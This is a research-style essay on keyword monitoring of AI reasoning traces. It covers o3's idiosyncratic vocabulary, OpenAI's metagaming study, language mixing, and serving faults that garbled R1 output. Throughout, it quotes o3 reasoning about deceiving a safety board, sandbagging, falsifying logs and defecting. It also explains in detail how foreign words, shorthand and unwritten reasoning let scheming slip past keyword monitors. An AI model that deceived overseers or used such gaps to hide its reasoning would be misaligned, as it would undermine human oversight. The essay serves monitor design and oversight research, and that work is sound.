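The evidence of a change is even weaker for GPT-5.2. Two traces printed in a paper on whether models can control their reasoning contain none of o3's odd words, though one reader thought their style still resembled o3's. If half of all GPT-5.2 traces contained such a word, a quarter of randomly chosen pairs would still contain none, and these two may not have been chosen at random.

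One of the researchers who studied o3 later wrote that the traces of newer models in the GPT-5 series read much more like an assistant's polished answers. This account is informed, because the researcher had access to raw traces that outsiders rarely see, but it includes no word counts. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had given it access to raw reasoning from GPT-5.6 Sol. METR observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment, but its published summary quotes none of the traces, so readers can't check them for o3's words.

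Part of o3's vocabulary therefore lasted through at least two later models. It is much less certain whether those words became rarer. Finding out would require word counts for o3 and its successors on the same prompts, which OpenAI is in the best position to produce.

### The dispute over selected excerpts

People choose which traces to publish, and strange passages are more likely to attract attention than dull ones. One critic in the 2026 discussion argued that the public evidence was therefore almost useless for judging how common strange passages were. The critic guessed that readers were seeing something like the oddest trace in a thousand, and so was reluctant to treat o3 as a guide to what future training would produce.

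Another participant replied with frequencies, including the 60,000-fold ratio for "overshadow" and a rate for "Redwood" of up to 0.35 uses per 1,000 tokens in some alignment tests. The participant also saw no reason for OpenAI to search for its strangest traces for its own blog. The critic conceded the main point and wrote, "I was wrong there; the weird words are very common."

The critic still maintained that people had chosen which traces readers could see. "Overshadow" may look sinister in a test of whether a model will deceive its overseers, but the critic suggested that it might look like boring filler if it were scattered through the reasoning on a school arithmetic problem. The critic also remained reluctant to give o3's language much weight in predictions about other models.

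One of the scheming paper's authors rejected the charge of selection, saying that the paper had almost always paired hand-picked examples with randomly chosen ones, and pointed out that its frequencies covered GPQA as well as the alignment tests. Including random examples addresses much of the complaint about that paper, but not about excerpts from other sources, such as METR's, which illustrate particular findings. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, although METR understood the review to concern confidential information and not its conclusions.

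The GPQA figures are evidence against the critic's original claim, because the odd words weren't confined to a few strange traces from alignment tests. But the figures somewhat support the suspicion that the words are often filler. If "overshadow" were mainly a term for oversight or deception, it should have been more common in the tests for scheming than in answers to science questions.

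## Finding words whose meaning has changed

A word count includes every use of a word, whatever it means, so it can miss meaning drift, a change in what a word refers to. Suppose a model writes "scoreboard" 40 times per million words at both an early and a late checkpoint. At the early checkpoint, 10% of the uses refer to a hidden grader that the task never mentions, and the rest refer to scoreboards in games. At the late checkpoint, 60% refer to a hidden grader. References to hidden graders have risen from 4 to 24 per million words, but the log ratio for "scoreboard" is zero.

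A monitor that looks for reasoning about graders will miss the new references if "scoreboard" isn't on its list. Its developer had a good reason to leave the word off, since most early uses were innocent. Drift can also cause false alarms, when a listed word becomes common in harmless work.

### Sampling and labelling a word's uses

A developer can catch this kind of change by running each checkpoint on the same prompts, taking about 100 uses of a word from each, and comparing what the word refers to. Taking at most one use per trace keeps a single degenerate loop from filling the sample. Each use needs a few sentences of context and the task's instructions, so that a reader can tell whether a phrase like "hidden tests" refers to something the task mentions or something the model brought up unprompted.

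Someone then labels each use as inside the story, outside the story or unclear. The "unclear" label is important, because a labeller who has to choose between the other two will see a meaning even where the text is just noise. Shuffling the checkpoints together also helps, because the labeller then can't tell which one a use came from.

With 100 uses per checkpoint, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be chance when the shares are near 50%. If a labeller gets 10% of uses wrong in each direction, a true rise from 10% to 60% will look like a rise from 18% to 58%. Errors made at the same rate at both checkpoints only shrink a real change. But a labeller who makes more mistakes on the later traces, because their language is odder, could produce a change where none exists.

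### "Watchers" and "scoreboard" in o3's training

The best evidence of meaning drift in reasoning traces comes from OpenAI's March 2026 study of metagaming, by Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI and Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers. They examined part of o3's reinforcement learning that came before any safety training and aimed only to make the model more capable.

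Researchers tested checkpoints from this stretch of training on alignment evaluations, which check whether a model will lie or break rules, and on OpenAI's internal sets of hard engineering tasks. Model-based monitors judged the traces. The share of traces in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% in the alignment evaluations, although the training included no alignment environments. That share stayed at zero on the engineering tasks. Metagaming, the broader category, rose on both.

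The model didn't get significantly better at telling tests from real use when the researchers asked it directly, so it may just have become more inclined to write about tests. Longer traces don't explain the rise either, because in one environment metagaming increased steadily while the reasoning stayed roughly the same length.

The researchers looked more closely at five of the alignment environments. They chose these five for technical reasons, so averages across them don't represent any natural population of tasks.

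| Environment | Situation |
|---|---|
| Powerseeking Survey Falsification | The model privately answers a survey that will decide its future powers, then has to send its answers to a safety board that rejects power-seeking ones |
| Sandbagging QA (No Goal) | The model learns that a high score on a set of questions will have an unwelcome result, such as blocking its deployment |
| Log Falsification | The model has to record values that break a limit, and can avoid penalties by falsifying them |
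| Impossible Coding Task | The model has to fix a software problem that has no solution, and can falsely claim success |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | The model plays a repeated game in which it can cooperate or deceive |

In these environments, the researchers tracked what "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" referred to at each checkpoint. The model rarely used these words early in the stretch but used them more often later, when a larger share of the uses referred to something outside the story. Because the words were rare at first, the early shares must come from few examples, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

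Schoen described the change in *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. At first, a "watcher" might be something within the task that checked the answer to a particular problem. Later, the model wrote about watchers who might judge its conduct. Schoen said that a language model did the labelling, so the shares also depend on how well that model understood o3's dialect.

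A trace that OpenAI published from the survey environment shows the later usage. The only overseer in the task is the safety board, but o3 wrote that a "scoreboard (Ear) will evaluate recorded functions call logs to grade us", and elsewhere wrote about whether to "produce high grade for autop-run watchers". The task mentions neither a scoreboard nor watchers, and it isn't clear what "Ear" means. A pattern that matched "board" anywhere in a word would have counted the safety board and the scoreboard together.

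A sensible keyword monitor would still have caught this trace, because it also contains "evaluation", "grader" and the remark that the conversation is "obviously a disguised test of deception". Recall depends on how many traces use "watchers" or "scoreboard" and none of the words already on the list. The study measured what the words referred to, not how many such traces there were.

A rise in such words isn't a reliable sign of worse behaviour either. In the survey environment, o3 wrote about a growing range of possible overseers and rewards during training, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started.

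### Choosing which words to check

OpenAI had to find "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" by extensive manual review, because a comparison with web text tends to miss ordinary English words. One way to shorten the search would be to have a model-based monitor flag traces that show metagaming, then list the nouns that appear in those traces with verbs such as "check", "grade" and "penalise". Someone would still have to read a short list of nouns, but not whole traces.

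The choice of prompts can also hide a change. OpenAI ran two versions of the sandbagging environment, in which the model could deliberately underperform. In one, a score above a threshold would block the model's deployment, and in the other, a score below it would. Reasoning about being in an evaluation rose significantly during training only in the version where a high score would block deployment. A developer who had sampled only the other version might have concluded that nothing had changed.

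In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, Nostalgebraist (2026) objected to the phrase "outside of the narrative of the scenario", which is central to OpenAI's definition of metagaming. Nostalgebraist argued that a model receives only text, that any capable model will consider where that text came from, and that the boundary of the "scenario" exists only in the mind of the person who wrote it. Schoen replied that the concept needed a better definition but still described something real. For example, if a model decides not to cheat because an action monitor might catch it, and the task mentions no monitor, the model is reasoning about something the task didn't supply.

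The objection is serious for anyone who wants to measure exactly how common metagaming is. It matters less for tracking a word, because the labeller can ask the narrower question of whether the instructions mention what the word refers to, and two people will usually agree on the answer. Even if the boundary is somewhat arbitrary, a labeller who applies the same boundary to every checkpoint can still detect a change.

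Models can also blur the distinctions between common words. In one Log Falsification trace, OpenAI found that o3 referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment" while reasoning about how its response would be scored. Schoen said in the interview that models use "train", "evaluation" and "benchmark" somewhat interchangeably. Separate word lists for suspected tests and suspected training would therefore not reliably distinguish the two.

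### "Redwood" as a general label

"Redwood" began as the name of Redwood Research. METR noticed that GPT-5 sometimes recognised a test correctly but wrongly credited it to that organisation. According to OpenAI's study, o3 seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation, and in the five environments it wrote the word more often than "OpenAI".

Another trace that OpenAI published shows how loosely o3 uses the name Redwood. The task came from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models know about their own circumstances. The model had to say whether an exam question about a patient with a bat-borne virus was part of a process by which developers oversee its behaviour. In its reasoning, o3 attributed the question to Redwood's "oversight" dataset, then considered a Redwood "Counterexample detection dataset" and a Redwood "situational awareness" dataset.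 It also claimed to remember similar questions about whales and the Berlin Wall, and it switched repeatedly between yes and no.

Taken literally, "Redwood" would mean that o3 knew, or thought it knew, who had written the test. The looser reading fits better, since o3 attaches the same name to different supposed datasets. Schoen also said that o3 would claim to have seen an exact prompt before and be completely wrong.

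"Redwood" could be a useful entry in a monitor for o3, because few ordinary coding or chemistry tasks involve the word. In a monitor for a model from another family, it might match only trees and place names. A developer should also check whether the name appears in the prompt, as it would if an employee of Redwood Research were using the model.

### Warning words in harmless work

Other words that look like evidence of bad intent also occur where there is nothing to hide, as "circumvent" does in o3's chemistry trace. The table compares uses from o3's published traces.

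| Word | Use connected with deception or honesty | Use without that connection |
|---|---|---|
| circumvent | Getting past the safety board by sending it false answers | Choosing an option in a chemistry question |
| disclaim | Admitting to the board that the answers had changed | "But the exam disclaim", in the same chemistry question |
| purposely | Answering questions incorrectly on purpose | Describing a survey as "purposely generic" |

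DeepSeek's R1 worked through the same chemistry question in ordinary English, so working through it didn't require the words "circumvent" or "disclaim". In the survey trace, by contrast, both words have a fairly clear meaning. "Circumvent" describes the plan to deceive the board, and "disclaim" describes the honest alternative. A monitor that treated "disclaim" as suspicious would flag the honest option in that trace.

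A word's meaning can also change within a single trace. A few steps after using "circumvent" for the plan to deceive, o3 wrote that it would search the workspace for "circumvent illusions", which has no obvious meaning. A single label for the whole trace would miss such changes, so labellers should judge each use separately.

"Purposely" is harder still. In one trace, o3 wrote that observers "will see we purposely purposely answered incorrectly", which is close to an admission of sandbagging despite the repeated word. But "purposely" also appears in degenerate loops, and o3 often uses it for the intentions of other people, such as whoever designed the test. Searching for "we purposely" would exclude many of those uses and still match the sentence above. It would miss "we could purposely misreport", which o3 wrote while planning what to tell the safety board, so the pattern should allow a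 word or two between "we" and "purposely".

### Asking o3 to explain its own words

If a model could define its own vocabulary, people would have much less labelling to do. The user whose request sent o3 into its 14-fold loop was asking it to define the phrase "marinade parted illusions overshadow vantage purposely Myself disclaim".

In its reasoning, o3 treated the phrase as a puzzle. It counted the letters in each word and turned the counts into letters of the alphabet, which gave "HFIJGHFH". It replaced the words with synonyms such as "soak", "split" and "mirages", and tried to rearrange their first letters into "misnamed", but none of them was an "n". It then guessed that the phrase was nonsense and fell into the loop. Afterwards it wrote "(lol)", wrote that it should think more simply, and tried a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. Several similar loops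 followed, and o3 never connected the phrase with the words it kept producing.

The user took this as some evidence, though not conclusive, that the words contribute little to o3's reasoning. A researcher who had studied o3's traces replied that the test gave no principled reason to think so. A model might use a word while reasoning and still be unable to explain it when a user presents it as a puzzle. People can have the same trouble with their own shorthand, although that is only an analogy. Schoen similarly reports that, in its ordinary answers, o3 doesn't recognise the odd words when someone asks about them.

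The user had a partial answer to this. Even when o3 produced the words in the middle of its own analysis, it didn't identify the resemblance, so the failure didn't occur only between the user's message and o3's reasoning. That makes it less likely that o3 has a definition it just can't retrieve in a different setting, but the words could still affect the next step in some other way.

The researcher and the user ended up with fairly similar views. The researcher was almost certain that identical repeated sequences had no function and that some individual uses had one, as in a line such as "watchers might check". The user agreed that removing the words entirely would probably harm the model's reasoning, and saw a continuous range from plausible uses to useless loops.

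In the later interview, Schoen estimated that the odd words made good sense about a third of the time and little sense otherwise. This was an informal impression from extensive reading. The team had hoped to compile a dictionary that gave each word one meaning, but the meanings depended too much on context. Schoen's best guess was that the words are much closer to noise than to a hidden code, but carry some signal that the model can use.

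A direct test would be to replace the odd words in a partial trace with neutral ones, let the model continue, and see whether its answers or actions change. Outside users of o3 can't do this because they can't access its raw reasoning or restart it from an edited trace. Schoen regretted that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b doesn't show the same kind of language, because outsiders could have run such experiments on it.

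A monitor's developer should distrust any glossary that the model supplies. Definitions from o3, for example, would have led the developer to look for anagrams.

### What "Myself" refers to

Readers disagree about what o3 means by "Myself", with a capital letter. Schoen thinks o3 tends to use it for the character that writes the reasoning, as distinct from ChatGPT, the assistant that writes the answer. Some traces support this directly. In one, o3 wrote "Myself (analysis channel) is internal", where the analysis channel is the part of its output that holds the reasoning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma environment, o3 reasoned that its opponent was probably ChatGPT, which would cooperate because of its training, so "Myself" could defect.

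The user who had asked o3 about the odd words had the same idea at first but later doubted it. In most traces, "Myself" seemed to be interchangeable with "I" or "we" and to mean only the language model writing the trace. The survey trace also contains evidence for this view, since o3 wrote both "Myself (the AI)" and "Myself is ChatGPT as usual". The researcher pointed out that o3's system prompts begin by identifying it as ChatGPT. The name would therefore appear in the traces whether or not o3 distinguished two characters.

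Schoen also suggested that the word can mean the current copy of the model rather than a future one, which would make sense in a survey about a future copy's powers. The Prisoner's Dilemma traces seem to show the clearest distinction between "Myself" and ChatGPT, but OpenAI released only a few of them. The public evidence is therefore too limited to settle the question, and o3 may well use the word in all of these ways.

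A monitor can cover o3's use of "Myself" even if the word's meaning is unsettled. Patterns for stated intentions often look for "I" or "we" followed by a verb such as "lie" or "hide". For o3, these patterns should also include "Myself", or they will miss sentences like "Myself can defect". But "Myself" also occurs in strings such as "vantage Myself overshadow", so it is of little use as a keyword by itself.

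### When the telltale reasoning disappears

Later training can remove the reasoning that a word list depends on. OpenAI compared the last checkpoint from o3's capability-focused training with the released version, which had then gone through safety training.

| Environment | Metagaming at the late checkpoint | Metagaming in released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
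| Sandbagging QA (No Goal) | 23.5% | 54.5% |

In Log Falsification, misaligned actions also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. o3 may have learned to record the values honestly for good reasons and no longer thought about who might be checking, or it may still have taken possible graders into account but stopped writing about them. OpenAI considers both explanations possible and is working on ways to tell them apart. The improvement in behaviour doesn't show which is right, because a model that expected a check without mentioning it would also have a reason to be honest.

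The other environments rule out the simplest versions of both explanations. Safety training can't have removed metagaming altogether, because metagaming barely fell in the coding task. The training also can't have taught o3 never to write about graders, because such reasoning more than doubled in the sandbagging task, where misaligned actions also rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The change in Log Falsification was specific to that kind of situation, perhaps because some of the safety training resembled it.

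A developer could look for unwritten reasoning by changing the situation described in the prompt instead of searching the traces. If o3 falsified logs more often when the prompt made a check seem impossible, its honesty would depend on whether it expected a check, even if the words "grader" and "watchers" never appeared in its traces.

An experiment in *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* also measured actions instead of words, counting how often a model followed a hint to output an odd number when it had an incentive to do so. Across different wordings of the instructions, o3's late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released model. This is modest evidence that training after the late checkpoint reduced the tendency to pursue reward, and not only the tendency to write about it. But outputting an odd number doesn't require the model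 to deceive anyone, so the result may not carry over to falsifying a log.

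## Telling language mixing and broken text from serving faults

A trace can also keep the reasoning a monitor is meant to catch but stop expressing it in plain English. Some models mix words from other languages into English sentences, and some drop vowels, spaces or verbs. Keyword monitors work poorly on both kinds of text. But a fault in the system that runs the model can produce very similar text, and then the system needs to be fixed rather than the word list.

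### What an English word list misses

An invented keyword list has four entries. "Hack" and "cheat" match at the start of a word, "grader" matches as a whole word, and "hidden test" matches as a phrase, all regardless of capitalization. None of the lines in this table produces a match, though the monitor's owner would want to see every one.

| Problem | Invented line | Entry that should match | Why it doesn't |
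|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign word | We can 作弊 because nobody opens the log | cheat | 作弊 means "cheat" but has no letters in common with it |
| Phrase in two scripts | The hidden 测试 read only one file | hidden test | 测试 means "test", and the entry needs both English words |
| No space between scripts | 直接hack分数 ("just hack the score") | hack | The program doesn't see the start of a word |
| Misspelling | Could hcak the score file | hack | Two letters have changed places |
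| Lost space | Thenhack the score file | hack | The word now starts with "then" |
| Shorthand | Grdr checks exit code only, so exit 0 | grader | The vowels are missing |

A missing space between scripts is easy to overlook, but it can make a keyword monitor miss "hack". Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, and Python's usual marker for the edge of a word treats Chinese characters as letters, so "hack" next to Chinese text is treated as part of a longer word. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a real trace in which QwQ-32B-Preview, an early Qwen reasoning model, ran the English word "maybe" straight into a Chinese sentence. A builder can fix this by setting the pattern to count only English letters as letters.

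Other repairs can cause false alarms. If the pattern lets any one letter differ, "hack" also matches "back", "pack" and "lack". Letting two neighbouring letters swap is safer, because "hcak" and "hakc" aren't English words. Dropping the rule that a match must begin at the start of a word catches "thenhack" but brings back false matches such as "shack".

Adding translations to the keyword list helps only if the model picks the foreign word the builder expected. Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, had a language model rate how well reasoning models switched languages. In traces written in response to Burmese prompts, the switches scored high for fluency but lower for accuracy, so they read naturally but could use the wrong term. Models also make spelling mistakes in other languages. One reader of open-weight traces found a Chinese phrase with the wrong character, one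 that sounds the same as the right one, which is a common mistake among people who type Chinese phonetically.

Shorthand is harder to list because a model can invent it partway through a trace. The same reader studied how DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training penalised long traces, solved puzzles about the order of events named after animals. The model wrote its early steps in fairly complete sentences, but later it dropped verbs and the spaces after commas, and shortened "dog" to "Dg" and "fish" to "Fs". These abbreviations often saved no tokens, so the reader suspected that the model was imitating human notes. A monitor could match a word at the start of such a trace and miss its abbreviation at the end.

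### Language mixing in DeepSeek's early models

In early 2025, DeepSeek attributed R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese to its base model, which was trained on several languages, especially those two. The model is now old, but DeepSeek documented its remedy unusually well. When training R1, it added the share of words in the target language directly to the rest of the reward. It also tested this language reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the smaller model's traces gradually became less consistent in language during training without the reward, but stayed consistent with it. Scores in mathematics were about the same with the reward, and scores in coding fell slightly.

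How strongly the language reward discourages a single foreign word depends on the other attempts at the same question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and one trace contains two Chinese words among 1,000, which lowers its reward by 0.002 points. If half of the 16 attempts are right, this changes the trace's advantage by only 0.004. But if all 16 are right and the other 15 are entirely in English, the language reward is the only difference between them. The advantage formula rescales that difference, giving the trace with the Chinese words an advantage of about −3.9. So the reward probably does most to remove stray words on questions the model already answers reliably, and least on hard ones.

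Li and colleagues later measured mixing in several models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The table gives their results for prompts in Chinese.

| Model | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Tokens in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
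| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

Despite the reward, R1 still mixed languages in more than a quarter of the problems. It did so more often than R1-Zero, which contradicts DeepSeek's account. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be because they always took the model's most likely token. The comparison also depends on the measure, since R1-Zero switched less often but had about twice the share of its tokens in another language, and that share is much closer to what DeepSeek's reward penalises.

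Mixing almost disappeared with English prompts, with QwQ-32B-Preview switching languages in 0.6% of the problems and R1 and R1-Zero in none. An English word list would have missed very little because of language mixing on these English mathematics problems, but it would have missed a good deal of the reasoning on the Chinese ones from the start.

### Non-Latin words in GPT-5.3-Codex

A year later, foreign words turned up in reasoning that was otherwise in English. OpenAI's February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex includes Apollo Research's tests of a near-final version of the model. Apollo found that 0.55% of its reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a GPT-5.2 variant called Robin Alpha. In a trace of 20,000 tokens, that is about 110 tokens for GPT-5.3-Codex, three for GPT-5 and two for Robin Alpha.

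Apollo reported that the words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, so a person who knows both languages can follow a sentence that a keyword monitor misses. Apollo also found more of these words in degraded stretches with repetitive loops, like those already described for o3. Some long loops could account for part of the increase, and the rate in ordinary reasoning may be lower than 0.55%.

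Even at the full rate, the average loss would be small if the substitutions were spread evenly. If each token is treated as a word, a trace whose only giveaway is one "hack" would lose it about once in 180 cases, and a five-word phrase would lose at least one word in 2.7% of cases. But the model may replace some words far more often than others. If it usually wrote "test" in Chinese, a monitor that depended on "hidden test" would lose most of its recall, and the overall share of foreign tokens would barely show it. A developer with access to the traces can check for this by translating the non-Latin words and counting how many match entries on the keyword list.

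### Why models switch language

Outcome-based reinforcement learning seems to encourage language mixing. In Li and colleagues' table, the ordinary assistant models Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3 mix less than the reasoning models of the same families. Li and colleagues also found that mixing increased across checkpoints of a smaller model as its reinforcement learning went on. Among attempts at the same question, those that mixed languages did better than the others, so training made mixing more likely.

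They tested whether the switches help by blocking QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English tokens when the prompt was in Chinese. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, but the model did better with the block on a set of fill-in problems from the Chinese college entrance examination. Switching can therefore help or harm, depending on which language suits the problem. The block may also have disturbed the model's reasoning in other ways, which would make the benefit of switching look larger than it is.

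Li and colleagues describe four common kinds of switch in this model:

- It used a short foreign phrase that was more precise or took fewer tokens, such as "undefined" in a Chinese sentence about division by zero.
- It kept technical terms such as "Pythagorean identity" in English.
- It wrote stock phrases such as "wait a minute" and "Final Answer" in English.
- It changed language completely when it got stuck, and often still failed to solve the problem.

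A list of hesitation keywords might still work to some extent on Chinese traces, because "wait" tends to stay in English. No one has shown that words for cheating also tend to stay in English.

Models also tend to move towards the languages they know best. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) found the most mixing when the prompt was in neither English nor Chinese. Mixing increased with task difficulty and was greater in science and mathematics than in other subjects. The final answers mostly stayed in the language of the prompt. Restricting models to the Latin alphabet on Hindi logic puzzles raised accuracy by 44% to 115% relative to the unrestricted models. The scripts in the reasoning also resembled those the researchers decoded from the models' internal layers, which suggests that the switches reflect how the models process the problem.

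Lin and Jurgens collected about 7,000 traces from 15 models and found that Arabic, Hindi and Thai prompts often led to reasoning mainly in Chinese, while most other languages led to reasoning mainly in English. In many cases, the model switched languages to translate part of the prompt or quote it in the original. A quotation can set off a false alarm in a keyword monitor, because a listed word in it comes from the user and not from the model's plan.

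The move towards English can also make cheating appear to increase. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) found that models' reasoning drifted during reinforcement learning towards the dominant language of their earlier training, even when the prompt was in another language. If a model cheats equally often on French prompts at two checkpoints, but writes "tricher" at the first and "cheat" at the second, an English keyword list will flag only the second. Developers should therefore compare flags separately for each prompt language.

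### Choosing a measure of mixing

Counting characters by script, as in Apollo's figures, is simple and catches even a single Chinese word in a long English trace. It misses French or Spanish words because they use the Latin alphabet. It may also count Greek letters in formulas as foreign text unless the developer excludes them.

Wang and colleagues instead ran a language detector on each line. This works for whole sentences in another language, including French, but an English line with one Chinese word will probably still count as English. The detector was unsure about many mixed-language lines, which the researchers labelled as unknown. Those lines are among the most likely to contain a word-list phrase interrupted by another language, so a developer shouldn't discard them.

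Lin and Jurgens labelled the language of each word with 93.3% accuracy on a test sample, which is good enough for studying heavily mixed traces. But if the labeller were equally inaccurate on nearly pure English text, it would make too many errors to measure a true rate of 0.55%.

They also used several measures that distinguish between patterns of mixing. One, the Code-Mixing Index, is the share of words outside the dominant language, leaving aside symbols that belong to no language. Another, the Integration Index, is the share of neighbouring pairs of words whose languages differ:

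$$I = \frac{\text{number of changes of language between neighbouring words}}{n - 1}$$

A 1,000-word trace with 800 English words and 200 Chinese words has a Code-Mixing Index of 0.2 however the words are arranged. If the Chinese words form one block in the middle, the language changes twice and $I$ is 0.002. If each Chinese word stands alone between English words, the language changes 400 times and $I$ is 0.4. An English keyword list misses the reasoning inside the block but still works on the rest of the trace. Scattered Chinese words break up many more English phrases, though the list can still match single English keywords around them.

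### How a hosting provider made R1 look illegible

All of these measures assume that the model produced the text in normal operation. A 2026 dispute about R1 showed how badly that assumption can fail. Many companies host copies of open-weight models such as R1, and the service OpenRouter passes users' requests to them. These companies may run the same model differently under the same name.

Arun Jose, who posts as Jozdien, had used OpenRouter for the paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. He sampled three responses from R1 to each of 100 difficult science questions from GPQA, leaving out the answer choices. GPT-4o then scored the reasoning for illegibility, with higher scores meaning harder to read. The mean score was 4.30, and the paper reported that 29.4% of R1's traces scored 7 or more.

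Nostalgebraist, who had used R1 a lot, found this surprising. The paper's examples contained strings such as "takeoffwhetherdenumg products", which looked like tokens picked almost at random. Nostalgebraist had seen similar "token soup" from badly configured copies of R1, in answers as well as in reasoning, and suspected that the provider was at fault.

Jose replied that he remembered some providers returning legible traces, but that they were marked as serving a quantised R1. Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory but can lower quality. When he excluded those providers, he found illegible traces fairly consistently. On this account, the illegible text came from the more faithful copies of the model. He added that a low temperature, which makes a model pick less likely tokens less often, also reduced illegibility.

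Nostalgebraist then repeated the experiment with Jose's code and settings, changing only the provider, from Targon to Novita, and published the results in April as *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026). As far as Nostalgebraist could tell, both providers used the same 8-bit quantisation, so quantisation alone couldn't explain the difference in results.

| | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
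| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The summary of the re-run rounds the new mean to 2.30. No Novita trace scored above 5, and only three scored 5. Nostalgebraist computed the 20.3% from Jose's published data and couldn't reproduce the paper's 29.4%, but both figures are far above zero.

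The accuracy figures suggest that Targon's copy was at fault. On questions where Targon's traces had averaged 7 or more for illegibility, 78% of Targon's answers were incorrect, compared with 48% of Novita's. Damaged numbers or a faulty setup would be expected to make a copy less accurate, and it is hard to see why they would make Novita's copy both clearer and more accurate. A comparison with DeepSeek's own service would have been ideal, but DeepSeek no longer offered R1 there.

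Jose found the re-run convincing. He wrote that bad setups had contaminated his results and that the paper therefore lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He also said he should have tested the providers' copies for capability instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels. Others had told him that GPT-4o scored some traces too high because they were hard to follow, though still legible, but he thought this was a smaller problem.

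He still argued that illegible reasoning might help a model reach an answer, even if clearer reasoning would help it more. In a separate test with 100 samples for each of 100 questions, he had found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness. Nostalgebraist agreed that the re-run hadn't tested whether the garbled text was better than no text.

The re-run removes most of the support for the claim that R1 often writes illegibly on these questions. A serving fault is a much weaker explanation for o3's vocabulary, because OpenAI ran that model itself, and words such as "vantage" recur in its traces in a way that random tokens wouldn't. The re-run also doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning produces illegible text by default, since that requires evidence from other models.

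### What to check before calling it drift

A developer should first restrict requests to one provider and record the provider for each request. By default, OpenRouter can send a request to another provider if the usual one is unavailable. If the old version ran on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, a change of provider could look like a change of vocabulary. Even a single provider may change its setup without notice, so the developer should also record the date.

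The sampling settings also have to match. DeepSeek lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7 in the second stage of R1's reinforcement learning because higher values led to incoherent text. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* found that sampling with more randomness amplified the drift between languages. Li and colleagues' odd result for R1-Zero suggests that always picking the most likely token can also affect the output. The developer's recommended settings are usually the best starting point, and a deployed monitor should also be tested at the settings its users choose.

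Token limits can cause a less visible problem by cutting reasoning traces short. In a first attempt at the re-run, some requests went to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Many of those responses had no final answer, apparently because the model ran out of room while it was still reasoning, so Nostalgebraist left Azure out. A word that a model tends to use near the end of its reasoning would seem to become rarer in such traces, even if the model's habits hadn't changed.

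Next, the developer should confirm that the text is a raw trace and not a summary. A summary may translate foreign words, correct spellings and expand shorthand, so a switch from raw traces to summaries could make a real problem seem to disappear. If the provider reports the number of reasoning tokens, the developer can compare it with the length of the visible text. If the model used 20,000 tokens and the text contains 600, the text is almost certainly a summary. A close match suggests that the text is raw but doesn't prove that nobody edited it.

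The next step is to rerun the same prompts on both versions of the model. If the old version now produces broken text too, the fault is probably in the serving system. Running the new version through a second provider and comparing accuracy on questions with known answers can reveal a fault that affects only the new version. A drop in accuracy is a useful warning sign, but a fault could garble a few traces without changing the average much.

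The route to a model can affect its output even when the provider seems to be the same. In a 2026 online discussion, one user reported that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes put a stray word, such as the Bulgarian "връщане", before its answer to a simple prompt. The user saw this when reaching Anthropic's service through OpenRouter, but not when calling Anthropic directly. The report covers only one prompt, and nobody established the cause. A script counter would still have recorded the word as language mixing.

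Serving faults still matter for keyword monitoring, because a word like "hack" is just as hard to match when a fault garbles it as when the model does. Adding the garbled spellings to the keyword list would be a poor fix, since the next fault will produce different ones. The developer has good reason to call the unusual text drift only if it persists in the new version across repeated runs and providers while the old version stays clean under the same conditions.

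## Measuring how much a monitor loses on a new model

Even if a developer has ruled out serving faults and the new model's vocabulary really has changed, the monitor may still work as well as before, provided the change affects only words unrelated to its keyword list. To find out, the developer has to measure recall and the false-positive rate again, because the number on a typical dashboard measures neither.

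That number is the flag rate, the share of all traces that the monitor flags. If $p$ is the true share of traces that show the behaviour, $R$ is recall and $F$ is the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{flag rate} = pR + (1-p)F.$$

Here $pR$ is the share of traces the monitor flags correctly, and $(1-p)F$ is the share it flags by mistake. A new model can change $p$, $R$ and $F$ at once, and many combinations give the same flag rate.

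### How drift changes the flag rate

| Change in the new model's traces | Recall, $R$ | False-positive rate, $F$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating appears in words that aren't on the list | Falls | Stays the same |
| A listed word becomes common in harmless work | Changes little | Rises |
| A listed word takes on a harmless meaning, and an unlisted word replaces it | Falls | Rises |
| Listed words appear in another language or with letters missing | Falls | Falls a little |
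| Traces get longer | Rises | Rises |

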